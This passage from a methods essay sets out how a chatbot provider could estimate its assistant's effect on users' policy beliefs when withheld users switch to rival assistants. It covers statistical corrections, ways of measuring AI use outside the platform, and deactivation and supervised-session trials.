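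*Compared to What?* (Feller, Grindal and colleagues, 2016) addresses the same problem in Head Start, using data on 4,385 children. It assumes that, after accounting for recorded characteristics, scores in each stratum follow a bell curve. The overall distribution is then the sum of two bell curves, and the centre of each can be estimated from the exact shape of that sum. The paper estimated that Head Start raised vocabulary scores by 0.23 standard deviations for children who would otherwise have been in home-based care (95% interval 0.15 to 0.30). For those who would have gone to another centre, the estimate was 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14). Kline and Walters found the same pattern under different assumptions, which makes the pattern more credible.

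The bell-curve assumption suits a vocabulary test better than a survey about policy. Feller and colleagues chose that test partly because its scores were roughly bell-shaped, and left out several tests whose scores were not. Survey answers on a 0-to-100 scale tend to cluster at 0, 50 and 100. Even if the answers in each stratum followed a perfect bell curve, the two strata in the table would be hard to separate. Their averages with A are 20 points apart, and if answers within each stratum have a standard deviation of 25, the combined distribution has only one peak. Feller and colleagues warn that standard methods can perform badly when the strata overlap this much.

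A provider could instead learn from the withheld group which traits go with switching, then use those traits to estimate the probability that each user of A in the offered group is a switcher. This requires *principal ignorability*, the assumption that stoppers and switchers with the same recorded traits would give the same answers, on average, when using A. *Principal Score Methods* (2016) calls such assumptions "quite heroic" for Head Start, even though researchers had the children's earlier test scores and family details. Asking about beliefs before a holdout would make the assumption more plausible, but two people who start with the same opinion may still differ in how easily AI changes it.

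Missing answers also make the effect harder to estimate. In the first year, 24% of Head Start's control group had no vocabulary score, compared with 13% of the children offered a place. Feller and colleagues had to assume that children with missing scores would have done as well as other children with the same characteristics, lottery result and care setting. A holdout survey would need a similar assumption.

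Feller and colleagues point out that the two Head Start estimates describe different children, so the difference between them is not the effect of other preschools compared with home care. In the chatbot example, subtracting 1 from 5 gives B's effect only because A has the same effect on stoppers and switchers.

### Asking people for their next choice

Before the random draw, the provider could ask everyone what they would use if the chatbot were unavailable, instead of predicting who would switch. If the answers were accurate, it could analyse people who said "no AI" separately from those who named another assistant. Dividing the ITT by the share who use A would give 5 points in the first group and 1 in the second.

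Kirkeboen, Leuven and Mogstad developed this approach in 2016 to study how much people earn after taking different university subjects. Heinesen, Hvid and colleagues (2022), in *Instrumental variables with unordered treatments*, restate the argument and apply it in Norway and Denmark. Applicants ranked the subjects they wanted, and admission cut-offs separated similar people who narrowly got into their preferred subject from those who narrowly missed it. The rankings indicated what each applicant would study if rejected.

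The method depends on people's stated next choice being their real one. It also depends on *irrelevance*, which in a holdout means that offering someone A doesn't change what else they use unless it leads them to use A. Heinesen and colleagues found clear signs that some people's real next choice differed from their stated one in Norway, and signs that both assumptions failed for some people in Denmark. The bias depends on how many people violate an assumption and how different their effects are, so it can be small even when a fair number of people violate one.

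In the chatbot example, the effect is 5 points for stoppers and 1 point for switchers. If 80% of each correctly predicted what they would do, the people who answered "no AI" would include 22.4 stoppers and 8.4 switchers per 100 eligible users. The estimate would then be 3.9 points for that group and 1.6 for those who named another assistant. Users answering a hypothetical question about losing a chatbot have less reason to be careful than university applicants ranking subjects. The provider could check the answers against what people in the withheld group later did.

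To estimate B's effect compared with no AI, the provider would need a second random draw that changes who uses B, such as a lottery for free subscriptions to it. Economists call such a draw an *instrument*. Irrelevance could fail here too, since an advertisement for B might remind people of A. In the Stanford programming course, for example, an email about GPT-4 may have sent some students to ChatGPT instead. The people who try B because of a free subscription may also differ from those who switch to it after losing A.

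"B" can stand for Gemini, Claude and many other assistants. *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* (Nibbering, Oosterveen and Silva, 2026) gives conditions under which researchers can group several treatments. Its result supports counting Gemini and Claude together as alternatives to A, provided that offering A doesn't move anyone from one alternative to another. The estimate is then an average over the alternatives that people choose. Grouping A with its rivals as "any AI" fails the conditions because withholding A moves people between assistants within the group. The paper also provides tests of the conditions, but these tests require separate data on each assistant.

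The provider can partly check whether offering A moves people between the alternatives. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) describes a general condition, *unordered monotonicity*, which rules out such moves. In a holdout, it implies that offering A cannot increase the share of people who use only B or the share who use no AI. The running example passes this check because the first share falls from 52% to 10% and the second from 48% to 20%. But a few people could still have joined one of these groups while many more left it.

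### Corrections from cancer trials

Cancer trials often let patients in the control group take the experimental drug once their disease gets worse. This "treatment switching" corresponds to crossover in a holdout, and it can make a drug that prolongs life look less effective than it is.

One correction is the *rank-preserving structural failure time model*, in which "failure" usually means death. It assumes that a month on the drug uses up some fixed fraction, *k*, of a month of the life the patient would have had without it:

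survival without the drug = months off the drug + *k* × months on the drug

If *k* is 0.5, a patient who lived six months before starting the drug and eight months on it would have lived 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10 months without it. The analyst tries different values of *k* until the calculated survival times without the drug are similar in the two assigned groups, as randomisation implies they should be. "Rank-preserving" means that the model assumes the drug does not change the order in which patients would die. The basic model also assumes that the drug has the same proportional effect whenever a patient starts it, which may be wrong if the drug works less well in advanced disease.

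A provider could adapt this to beliefs by subtracting an assumed AI effect from the answer of everyone who used AI, and finding the value that makes the group averages equal. In the original running example, the average is 53.9 in the offered group, where 80% use some AI, and 52.08 in the withheld group, where 52% do. If every assistant has the same effect, *e*, then 53.9 − 0.80*e* = 52.08 − 0.52*e*, and *e* is 6.5. A Wald estimate with "any AI" as the treatment would give the same wrong answer. The correction suits patients who switch to the drug in the trial, but most chatbot users would switch to a different product.

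The provider can do better if it knows how strong B is relative to A. If B's effect is a fraction *r* of A's, the formula becomes:

effect of A = 1.82 ÷ (0.70 − 0.42*r*)

An *r* of 0.5 gives an estimate of 3.7 points, and the true value of 0.8 gives 5. One random assignment is not enough to estimate *r*, but a separate experiment could estimate it by having people discuss the same policy with A, B or neither. That estimate would be useful only if the ratio from a short conversation also held for weeks of ordinary use.

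With *inverse probability of censoring weights*, the analyst stops counting control patients when they switch treatment and gives more weight to similar patients who have not switched. Suppose a chatbot provider can use people's activity before the holdout to identify the 70 in every 100 who would use A. Suppose also that, without AI, support for the policy would be 60 among heavy users and 40 among light users.

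| Previous use of A | People per 100 | Switch to B | Use no AI | Weight for each person without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 40 | 32 | 8 | 40 ÷ 8 = 5 |
| Light | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 |

Dropping the switchers leaves 28 people in the withheld group, whose average support is 45.7. The 70 users of A in the offered group average 56.4, so A appears to raise support by 10.7 points. This estimate is too high because too few of the 28 are heavy users, who support the policy more. Applying the weights raises the average of the 28 to 51.4 and reduces the difference to the correct 5 points.

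Unlike principal stratification and the selection model's main estimates, weighting gives an effect against no AI for all of A's users, including switchers. It assumes that switchers would have believed the same things without AI as stoppers with the same recorded traits, which could easily be wrong. Suppose the 8 heavy users who go without AI are unusually sceptical and average 50 in support for the policy, while heavy users as a whole would still average 60 without AI. The weighted estimate is then 10.7 points, more than twice the true effect. If every heavy user switched, no stoppers would be left to represent them.

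Cancer trials have an advantage here because doctors regularly record disease progression, which often leads to a switch. A chatbot provider has detailed records from before the holdout, but it collects little data on withheld users during the holdout, when they decide whether to switch.

### What a provider could do with its logs and one survey

A provider could calculate the bounds from its logs and a single survey at the end of the holdout. The survey would ask both groups about their beliefs and which AI tools they had used. The lower bound wouldn't require the question about AI tools. If the survey also asked which assistants people had used before the holdout, the provider could compare groups with different substitution shares, though people might misremember what they had used.

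The provider could use the same data to calculate censoring weights or predict who would switch. With months of logs, those predictions could be more accurate than researchers can usually make. But logs contain little information about a person's politics or trust in AI, which may affect both switching and beliefs. The provider could also use selection models and methods that assume a normal distribution, but the results would depend heavily on assumptions it could not fully check.

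The provider would need another survey before the draw to ask people for their next choice. If it waited until the end, losing the chatbot could already have changed the withheld group's answers. Estimating B's own effect would require a second random draw or a separate experiment.

None of these methods appears to have been tried on a holdout of a single chatbot, as no published holdout of this kind seems to have recorded which other assistants people used. For a first attempt, the bounds are the best choice because readers can see how each assumption changes the result. The provider could report an effect of at least 2.6 points if B does not push people in the opposite direction from A. The upper bound is 6.5 points if B is also no stronger than A and A influences stoppers and switchers equally. If A instead influences switchers up to twice as much as stoppers, the upper bound rises to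 10.4. A weighted estimate of 5 points would look more precise, but it could be wrong by more than 3.9 points, the width of the 2.6-to-6.5 range, if stoppers and switchers differ in an important way that the logs don't record.

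## Measuring AI use outside the provider's platform

The 6.5-point upper bound depends on knowing that 28 of every 100 users stop using AI when they lose chatbot A. The provider can't see this in its own logs, so it has to ask people, get their permission to track them, or look for signs of AI in what they write. All of these methods miss some AI use, and missing half of it would push the upper bound below A's true effect.

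### Asking people

The cheapest method is to ask people about their AI use outside the provider's platform in the same survey that measures their beliefs. They may answer wrongly because they don't want to admit to using AI or don't remember.

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, studied reluctance to admit use among 338 University of Chicago undergraduates. About 60% reported using AI themselves, compared with about 90% when the question was about their peers. Every student is also someone else's peer, so accurate answers to the two questions should roughly agree. In a second survey, of 98 undergraduates, respondents associated admitting to AI use with seeming lazy or unable to do the work. The paper concludes that this embarrassment is a key cause of the gap. Another possible cause, described by The Hechinger Report, is that students overestimate their peers' AI use,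 as they often do with heavy drinking. Without a record of actual use, nobody can tell how much of the 30-point gap comes from each.

People may also over-report their AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agrees with his interviewer that employees might do this where employers want them to use AI. Withheld users in a holdout have less reason to misreport their use in either direction, because nobody has told them to use AI or avoid it.

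Forgetting is probably the bigger problem in a holdout. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) compared survey answers from 24 ChatGPT users with 24 donated chat histories, without linking the two. Daily use was roughly similar in both, but one-line prompts were about 42 percentage points more common in the histories. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. The samples are tiny, but a study of beliefs needs to count brief uses such as a one-line question about a carbon tax. *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* cites a meta-analysis of digital media use more broadly, in which people's reports correlated only moderately with logs.

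Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, tested whether more people admit to using AI when their answers are more private. They surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Of those they asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The others took part in a *list experiment*, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Only some of the lists include the statement about AI, and the difference in average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. That estimate was 14.2%, not significantly higher than the 11.3% from direct questioning.

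The researchers also examined the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these, 68.4% had used it on a study at least once. This was a different group from the people surveyed and more inclined toward AI, but about 63% of those surveyed also used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users had behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed would have used AI on a study, nearly four times the share who reported it. That estimate is probably too high, because the 408 had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT at least once. Still, the small difference between the direct question and the list experiment suggests that people underreport AI use more because they forget, or don't count a quick question as "help", than because they are ashamed.

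The measured rate of AI use also depends on how much use counts. Of the 408 people, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study, but only 13.5% had used it for at least 2% of their submissions. A holdout survey that measures "any" AI use over eight weeks will likewise count someone who asked Gemini one question the same as someone who used it every day.

### Amnesty questions

Some researchers ask about AI use at the end of a study and promise not to penalize participants for an honest answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) did this in a survey about drones and privacy, telling participants that their answer would not affect their pay. None of the 150 Prolific participants reported using AI, but copying and pasting patterns suggested that 4 of 50 had used it in the standard version of the survey.

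On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online work, 19 of 49 participants admitted using AI. A check for copying and pasting had flagged 17 of them, but it also flagged 22 participants who denied using AI. The admissions are also doubtful, because some participants may have been clicking at random.

People seem more willing to admit using AI in general than in the study they are taking. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports on a survey of about 800 Prolific users. The researchers promised them that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies, and nearly a third said they had used AI for some of their survey answers.

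An amnesty, or a promise not to punish participants for reporting AI use, makes most sense when they have agreed to avoid AI. Withheld users in an ordinary holdout have made no such agreement, so an amnesty could make them wonder whether they have broken a rule. *The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that methods for encouraging honest answers can backfire by making a question seem more sensitive. A plain question that names the main assistants would probably work better for these users.

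### Tracking software and network logs

Some market-research firms pay people to let software record the websites they visit. For Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), researchers bought a month of these records for 900 US adults. They identified visits to AI tools by comparing web addresses with a list that included ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Similar records could show a provider when a withheld user opened Gemini and for how long, even if the user forgot.

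But the software covered only browsers on the personal devices that people had registered. It would have missed use of the Claude app on a phone or Copilot on an office computer, and a list of addresses also misses any chatbot that isn't on it. These gaps matter because a few missed visits could be all of a light user's AI use, and most people are light users. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study of more than 14 million website visits in which AI accounted for less than 1% of most people's browsing.

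An employer or university can log which sites the devices on its network contact. These logs usually don't show the content of conversations, which is encrypted, and they don't cover phones using mobile data. They also don't show whether a Google search produced an AI summary, because searches with and without one go to the same site. A chatbot provider has no access to such logs for most of its users.

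Web-traffic firms estimate how many visits each chatbot gets in a country, and the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses such estimates to track AI adoption. These estimates can't be used to measure a first stage (the effect of assignment on AI use), because nobody can separate the visits of users who were offered the AI from those of users who had it withheld.

### Donated chat histories and phone records

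Chat histories contain the exact words of each conversation, which tracking software usually misses. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers collected histories from 300 users, who obtained them from OpenAI through their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A user in Europe assigned to the no-AI group could request their history from Google or Anthropic in the same way.

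Sehgal and colleagues compared the times of ChatGPT messages with the times of 712,930 Prolific submissions. People had sent ChatGPT a message during 12,564 of the submissions, but many of those messages had nothing to do with the study. The researchers used a language model to classify the exchanges, and it found that ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 cases, or 1% of all submissions. Timing alone would therefore have overstated AI assistance by more than three quarters. In a sample of 100 overlapping submissions, a human coder agreed with the model's classification on 88.

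A donated history covers one account with one company. Of the 408 workers, 76.5% said they also used another chatbot more than once a month, but the researchers did not collect those histories. In a holdout of ChatGPT, the provider would need the histories from other chatbots to detect substitution. It would have to request a separate export for each rival, and deleted conversations could still leave gaps.

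Phone screen-time records cover many apps. According to *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, tools such as Apple's Screen Time show the minutes spent in each app but little about what a person did there. Time spent using Gemini in a browser would therefore count as browser time, and Copilot in Word as Word time. People usually have to find and upload the records themselves, and only 13–35% of those asked do so.

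Even with exact usage times, the provider must decide how many minutes make someone a user. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that, judging by the devices of 6,488 US children and teenagers, 31.9% had used a generative AI app, but only 25.9% had used one for at least three minutes. More intrusive software can also record the questions people ask. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* identified topics from what young people typed into AI apps.

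### Traces in the work itself

When a study includes a writing task, researchers can look for signs of AI use in how participants write. Xu and Malkin recorded typing, pasting and tab switches. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who pasted text at least once per open-ended question, which can catch someone who gives a chatbot a screenshot instead of copying the questions. These rules miss someone who reads an answer on a phone and retypes it, and they can wrongly flag someone who drafts in Word.

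Tab switching was a much weaker sign, producing many false alarms and missing many people who had admitted using AI or whom the other rules had identified. Two raters who read the answers did better, but they still missed 11 people identified in those ways and suspected 6 others. Xu and Malkin had no record of who had really used AI, so none of these comparisons gives a true error rate.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) combined several signs of outside AI use in an online trial of 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Participants read an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, studied a short report, and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 built into the page. The researchers told everyone not to leave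 the page or consult outside sources, and anyone who left saw a warning.

The software recorded that 31% of the control group left the page anyway, as did 19% of those with the assistant. People leave for many reasons, such as reading a message, so leaving is weak evidence of AI use. The researchers therefore also saved a copy of each reply every minute and looked for two signs of AI use in the copies from controls who had left.

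One measure of AI use was direct evidence in the text, such as emojis, bullet points or part of a chatbot conversation. The researchers had minute-by-minute copies of the text, so they could find this evidence even if the participant deleted it before submitting. This measure flagged 6% of the control group. It can miss AI text that looks like ordinary prose, and it can wrongly flag a person who likes bullet points.

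The other sign was a sudden jump in the length of a reply. Among participants with the built-in assistant, the median of each person's largest increase in one minute was 198 words for those who used it and 28 for those who did not. Cruces and colleagues flagged control participants whose reply grew by more than 75 words in a minute, though a quarter of the assistant's users did not exceed that cut-off. This rule alone flagged 12% of the control group.

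Together the two signs flagged 13% of people, 6% through direct evidence of AI use and another 7% through jumps alone. About 5% showed both signs, so most people with direct evidence also had a jump. This gives some reassurance that the two signs detect the same behaviour.

The jump rule can wrongly flag a very fast typist or someone who pastes a draft from another program. It can also miss a person who takes ideas from ChatGPT and writes them up slowly. If controls pasted AI text in the same way as the assistant's users, the rule would miss about a quarter of them, and correcting for this would raise the 12% to about 16%. The researchers could not use either sign to detect a control who stayed on the page and consulted ChatGPT on a phone, because they checked only controls who had left the page.

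In the group with the assistant, 84% used it, while 13% of controls used AI, a difference of about 70 points. This difference was almost the same for people with more and less education. Cruces and colleagues describe their main results as conservative because outside AI probably improved some of the control group's replies. That is reasonable for a writing task, where nearly any good chatbot helps, but not always for a study that measures beliefs.

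These methods suit a single task that takes twenty minutes. If someone discusses a tax with Gemini in week three, copy-and-paste records from the provider's week-eight survey can't reveal it. They could at most show that someone used a chatbot to answer the survey. Sehgal and colleagues found that 55% of AI-assisted submissions contained AI help with a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude. That problem is small while only 1% of submissions involve AI, but it affects the measurement of beliefs as well as AI use.

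### AI summaries and other embedded AI

People who open Claude know they have used AI, but people who read the AI summary at the top of a Google results page may remember only that they looked something up.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used the browsing records of the 900 adults described above to find out when people saw AI summaries. The records held the address of each page visited in March 2025, but not its contents, so on 10 and 11 April the researchers fetched the results page for every Google search in the records and checked whether it had an AI Overview. About 18% of the 68,879 distinct searches had one. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 58% of the 900 people made at least one such search during the month.

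These figures are reconstructions. Google may have shown a summary in April for a search that had none in March, or the reverse, and the wording may have changed. The records also don't show whether anyone read a summary, only that one was probably on the screen.

A log of clicks would have missed nearly all of this exposure. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without a summary. Some had presumably read what they needed and stopped, but a list of visited addresses doesn't distinguish them from people who gave up.

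*SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that records AI summaries on Google and Bing as they appear, along with searches, typing and scrolling. It captured the summaries correctly in scripted tests, but the researchers have not yet reported on its use with real participants. It doesn't work in Safari or Firefox, and it needs updating when a search engine changes its layout. The researchers designed it for laboratory sessions rather than weeks of everyday browsing.

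Asking participants would miss most of the detail in browsing records. A participant is unlikely to recall how many summaries they saw in eight weeks, which ones concerned the policy in the survey, or what those summaries said. But asking can show whether a participant thinks they read the summaries at all, which a browsing record can't.

In the running example, whether people remember reading AI summaries can change the estimate more than the chatbot does. When 20 of the 28 people who stop using assistants still read AI summaries, and the provider counts those as AI use, the first stage is 0.08 if all 20 report them. Dividing the ITT of 1.62 by 0.08 gives an estimate of about 20 points. If half of the 20 forget, the first stage is 0.18 and the estimate is 9 points. If all of them forget, the first stage is 0.28 and the estimate is 5.8 points.

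### How missed use changes the estimates

In the original example, without summaries, the provider has complete logs for A but must detect B use by other means. Suppose it detects half of the people who use only B. In the offered group, it detects the 70 users of A and 5 of the 10 who use only B, so 75% appear to use AI instead of 80%. In the withheld group, it detects 26 of the 52 users of B. The first stage for "any AI" appears to be 0.75 − 0.26 = 0.49 instead of 0.28, and the estimate is 1.82 ÷ 0.49 = 3.7 points instead of 6.5.

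The estimate falls because the provider misses 26 AI users in the withheld group and only 5 in the offered group. Withholding A therefore appears to have stopped far more people from using AI than it did, so the provider divides the same difference in beliefs by too large a difference in AI use.

| Share of B users detected | Apparent first stage | "Any AI" estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 2.6 |
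| Half | 0.49 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 0.364 | 5.0 |
| All | 0.28 | 6.5 |

With no detection, the estimate is the same as the one for "used A". At 80% detection, it equals A's true effect of 5 points only because missing a fifth of B's users happens to cancel the error from treating A and B as the same. A provider that improved its detection from 80% to 100% would get a worse estimate of A's effect.

Undercounting B's users can also make the bounds from the previous section wrong. If 42 people per 100 switched to B but the provider detected only half of them, it would count 21 and estimate the substitution share at 30% instead of 60%. It would then report that A's effect is between 2.6 and 3.7 points, when the true value is above that range. The lower bound would still be correct because it is calculated from A's logs alone.

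Using the same imperfect method for both chatbots has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. If the provider ignored its logs and relied on a survey in which half of all AI users forgot their use, 40% of the offered group and 26% of the withheld group would report using AI. The first stage would be 0.14 and the estimate 13 points. Counting non-users as users also raises the estimate. If the provider detected every user but also counted a tenth of non-users as users, the first stage would fall to about 0.25 and the estimate would rise to 7.2 points.

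A provider that knew the survey's detection rate could correct the count. If a closely tracked subsample showed that the survey detects half of B's users, the provider could double the 5 and the 26 and recover the true first stage of 0.28. This works only if the detection rate is the same in both groups. It may differ, because someone who has just moved all their work to Gemini is probably more likely to remember using it than someone who opens it once a month.

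None of these errors changes the ITT of 1.82, because the provider calculates it without data on who used AI. The estimate of 2.6 for "used A" is also unaffected as long as the logs for A are complete. The logs would be incomplete if withheld users reached A through second accounts that the provider failed to recognise.

The Argentine trial shows the same contrast. Access to the assistant raised scores among less-educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations, a figure that does not depend on detecting outside AI use. Dividing it by the measured 70-percentage-point difference in use would give an estimated effect of AI use of about 1.8 standard deviations. If the researchers had detected only half of the controls in this group who used AI, the true difference would be 59 points and the effect about 2.1.

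### Consent and the people who agree to tracking

Chat histories and browsing records can reveal illnesses, debts and political views. He et al. advise researchers to collect only what they need, to tell participants when recording starts and stops, and to keep personal accounts and very private searches out of the study. These limits are reasonable in a laboratory, but over eight weeks of ordinary life they would exclude much of the AI use that researchers need to measure in a holdout. Users may also be uneasy about giving one AI company a record of their conversations with its competitors' chatbots.

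To calculate a first stage, the provider needs only the share of AI users in each assigned group, so an independent research organisation could hold the records and pass on two percentages. A list experiment could also supply those shares without anyone revealing whether they use AI, though less precisely. Sehgal and colleagues' list estimate, based on about 2,000 people, had a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. With 2,000 people in each group of a holdout, the margin for the first stage would be roughly 6 points. The weighting and stratification methods in the previous section require more personal data, because the analyst has to link each person's AI use to their beliefs.

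People who know that researchers are watching may also change what they do. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record their typing and clicks, which may have discouraged some from using AI or led them to use another device. They detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants who were also asked not to use it, compared with 4 of 50 who were not asked. That difference could be due to chance. If tracked users in a holdout similarly avoided Gemini, the ITT itself would change, because more of the withheld group would go without AI.

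Collecting old records keeps a study from changing the behavior it measures, since that behavior has already happened. Sehgal and colleagues asked for Prolific records months after participants had donated their chat histories for a different study. The invitation did not mention those histories, although the consent form said that the researchers might connect the responses to earlier research records. Leaving the histories out of the invitation made it harder for people to hide their AI use, but also meant they knew less about the study's purpose when they agreed.

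People who share their data may not be typical. Of the 2,884 ChatGPT users who were eligible for that earlier study, 767 completed it and donated their histories, and 425 of these later shared their Prolific records. The 425 used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who dropped out at the last step, but that comparison leaves out the more than 2,000 people who never donated a history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that donors had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves to the chatbots. People who used the chatbot more intensively and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate.

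In a holdout, such differences would distort the first stage even if the tracking were perfect. If 70% of the chatbot users who agreed to tracking switched to B, compared with 60% of all chatbot users, the provider would calculate a first stage of 0.21 and an "any AI" estimate of 8.7 points instead of 6.5. Losing the chatbot could also make people less willing to agree to tracking, so a provider that asked for consent only after the random draw might track different kinds of people in the two groups.

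## Designs that come closer to a comparison with no AI

A researcher can try to stop users who are denied one AI tool from turning to others, instead of estimating how many did. This requires the users' agreement, and usually payment or supervision. Such studies are therefore far smaller than a provider's holdout, and the people in them may be less typical.

### Paying people to give up every assistant

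The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, which ran from May to July 2026, comes closest to a no-AI condition in everyday life. The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific. The 1,250 who qualified had used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day, browsed mainly in Chrome, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers invited all of them, and 625 took part.

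Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to go two weeks without AI assistants and a control group of 319 to go one day. They hoped that giving the control group some of the same experience would keep dropout rates similar between the groups and discourage participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

During the no-AI period, a Chrome extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI assistants and every page under them. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes conversations on phones and other computers. Anyone who sent ChatGPT a message or admitted using an assistant counted as breaking the rules.

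Among people who completed the final survey, 81.4% of the two-week group and 91.6% of the one-day group complied fully. By comparison, only 40% of chatbot A's users in the running example go without AI when the provider withholds A. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also reported seeing others in person more often. The study did not measure political beliefs, but a researcher could add questions about them to the same design.

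The paper's supplement includes a local average treatment effect (LATE) analysis, and the compliance figures allow a rough version. If the rule-breakers had used AI as usual for the whole two weeks, the effect among people who complied would be 0.10 ÷ 0.814, or about 0.12 standard deviations. This estimate is too high if many rule-breakers sent only a message or two, and too low if some of the people who seemed to comply were using Gemini on their phones.

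Although the one-day group had the easier task, 25.7% of its members did not complete the final survey, compared with 14.1% of the two-week group. The bonus for complying may explain this, since it was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. If everyone who would finish in the one-day group would also finish in the two-week group, about 14% of the two-week finishers had no counterpart in the one-day group. To produce the whole result in a simple comparison of final answers, these extra people would need to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the rest. That seems unlikely, though a smaller difference could account for part of the result. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates.

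Participants could still use AI in Safari or a phone app, which a Chrome extension can't block. The account log would show ChatGPT use there, but the researchers relied on self-reports for Gemini, Claude and other assistants, and admitting a violation could cost a participant $80. Blocking by address also can't remove AI summaries from Google results without blocking Google Search itself, so many participants probably still saw them. If summaries alone raised support for a policy by 1 point, as in one version of the running example, a trial like this would estimate A's effect as 4 points instead of 5.

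Two weeks without AI also don't undo what people learned from it before. Someone who formed an opinion about a carbon tax with ChatGPT's help last year will probably still hold it. A trial that takes AI away therefore measures the effect of continued use, which may be smaller than the effect of having used AI at all. A trial could instead give AI to people who have never used it, but Zhao and colleagues note that there are fewer and fewer of them.

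Effects can outlast the ban. Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered the follow-up survey. A researcher therefore couldn't safely recruit fewer people by having the same participants spend two weeks without AI and then two weeks with it.

Such a trial needs fewer people than a holdout because everyone in it uses the chatbot and few replace it. If A raises support by 5 points and everyone assigned to go without AI does so, about 390 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 2,960 in the holdout. If 19% of the no-AI group kept using A as usual, each group would need about 590. But detecting an effect as small as that of the quiet persuasion in the eight-week experiment would still require about 13,600 people in each group. Paying the no-AI group $40 a week for eight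 weeks would then cost about $4.4 million.

### Supervised sessions

In a session of about an hour, researchers can watch participants to check whether they use AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026) did this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students in one computer lab could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open, while the rules in a parallel lab forbade AI.

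Students put their phones away, and two proctors in each lab recorded violations on a seating chart. Software also saved the essays periodically to catch large blocks of text that appeared suddenly. Only 1–2% of the control group used AI, depending on the measure, and access to AI raised use by 67 percentage points.

Access also raised scores on a test taken immediately afterwards by 6.7 percentage points. Dividing that by the first stage of 0.673 gives an effect of about 10 points among students who used ChatGPT because they had access. Almost nobody in the control group found a replacement, so this is close to a comparison with no assistant.

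The control group was probably exposed to some AI, however. Its computers started with Google open in a tab, and Google was already showing AI summaries above some results. AI-detection software also flagged 12.8% of the text in the control group's essays. Contractor and Reyes attribute this to some mix of hidden AI use, false alarms and students who naturally write like a chatbot.

Having access to AI also made students more likely to break the rules on a later test that banned outside help. The rate of rule-breaking was 4.9% in the control group and 12.6 percentage points higher among students from the AI lab. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this difference could explain at most about a third of the gain in scores. In a study of beliefs, supervisors would also have to watch both groups while they answered the survey.

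*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* removed AI from search as well, comparing 29 students who used ChatGPT with 26 who searched Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on three programming problems and the search group 69%. But the ChatGPT group remembered less about the problems, scoring 41% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 53% for the search group.

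That study has a cleaner no-AI condition than Middlebury's, but a less realistic one, since students ordinarily see AI summaries when they search. The researchers accepted this to separate searching from using AI. The ChatGPT group had no search engine, so the study compares ChatGPT without search against search without AI, although people who have a chatbot can ordinarily use both. The researchers also made a per-protocol exclusion of one student who had ChatGPT but never used it, which is too small to matter much here.

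For a study of beliefs, people could spend half an hour reading about a carbon tax with or without a chatbot, then answer questions a week later. At Middlebury, the AI group still scored 5.1 points higher after a week, though students were free to use AI during that week. A session like this measures the effect of one sitting, and researchers can't supervise people for the eight weeks over which small influences might build up.

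### People who refuse to work without AI

A strict ban can also discourage people from taking part. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem in a study of experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). From August 2025, 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took.

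More developers declined to join than in the first study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of those who did join said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse.

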